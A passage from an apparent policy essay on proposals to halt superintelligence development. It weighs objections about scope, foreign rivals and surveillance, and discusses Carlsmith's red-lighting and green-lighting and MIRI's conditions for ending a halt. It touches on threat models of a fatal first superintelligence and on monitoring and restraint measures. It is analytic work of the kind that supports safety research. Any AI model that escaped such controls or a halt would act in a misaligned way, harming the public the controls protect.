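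As that title suggests, one objection is that the bill covers too much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also objected to its scope. A ban only on superintelligence would come too late if the first superintelligence were fatal, so the law has to cover weaker systems. But some traits that might lead to superintelligence, such as skill at programming, also make current models useful.

MIRI's researchers faced the same problem and drafted a broad prohibition. It covers activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. But they warn that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that the law did not mention. Limits on operations and chips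 give developers a clear rule, which a list of traits may not, but those limits become a less accurate measure of danger as algorithms improve.

Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and wants the next Congress to make it a priority. That would partly address the objection about scope, because most users of AI do not need it to design its own successor. But the ban would be difficult to enforce. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so officials would have to decide how much human involvement is enough and then check for it inside those companies.

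Another objection, with which Scher and colleagues largely agree, is that rivals abroad would continue. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years. On those figures, a national ban would give researchers too little time to solve alignment unless it helped bring about an international one.

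Advocates can reply that it might, because China has little reason to stop while American companies race ahead. Scher and colleagues also argue that the two governments would not have to trust each other, since each could verify what the other was doing. Neither government was concerned enough to agree to a halt in mid-2025. Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than putting inspectors in data centres, but arms control has often started with modest measures, as MIRI's plan would.

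Amodei's worry about authoritarian states also applies to the halt, because the halt would require governments to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could abuse these powers, but they argue that uncontrolled development is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, the surveillance would start long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

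### Knowing when a halt can end

Carlsmith distinguishes three things people need to develop AI safely. "Safety progress" means getting better at building more capable AI without disaster. "Risk evaluation" means tracking how dangerous the next step would be, and "capability restraint" means being able to hold development back when necessary. Restraint matters because safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it. But time alone does not make a superintelligence safe, so a halt without safety research would mainly postpone the danger.

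Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would use a good deal of restraint, even though this would delay the benefits of AI for people alive today. But he has doubts about how well restraint would work in practice. He is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreements, though less so about national regulation. He also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

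Carlsmith calls a simple stop "red-lighting" and approval for further development "green-lighting". Stopping is easier to organise, because inspectors only need to establish that nobody is training a prohibited model. To approve the next step, they would have to judge whether a particular system was safe. He expects countries would struggle to make that judgment together without sharing their algorithms, which few would want to do. Sharing could also concentrate AI development in a single project. Governments could postpone these questions, but they would need answers quickly if the halt began to fail.

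MIRI's draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a strong alignment research field that has been solving problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Checking these conditions would raise the same problems that weaken today's tests. Researchers could test their methods only on systems weaker than the one they planned to build. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument, developers would still get only one try at the first superintelligence after a halt.

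Suppose governments consider ending a halt when there is a 50 per cent chance that researchers have solved alignment. Their tests reject 80 per cent of solutions that would fail and wrongly reject 20 per cent of those that would work. A solution that passes still has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the tests rejected 95 per cent of bad solutions, that chance would fall to about 6 per cent. Wrong rejections are also a problem, because they prolong a halt that may be getting harder to enforce.

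A halt would help researchers improve those tests in some ways. They could study the same models for years instead of starting again every few months, and they would face less commercial pressure to declare a model safe. Interpretability would be especially useful, because a good explanation of why a method works would give more reason to trust it on a new system than a list of passed tests would.

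The research ban could hinder interpretability research, however, because interpretability findings can also help developers improve their models, as H3 and Goodfire's work showed. MIRI's draft counts architectures and reinforcement learning algorithms among the methods used to create frontier models, so officials might have to restrict this kind of work. They would need to restrict it enough to keep the compute limits from eroding, but not so much that they slowed the research that could allow the halt to end.
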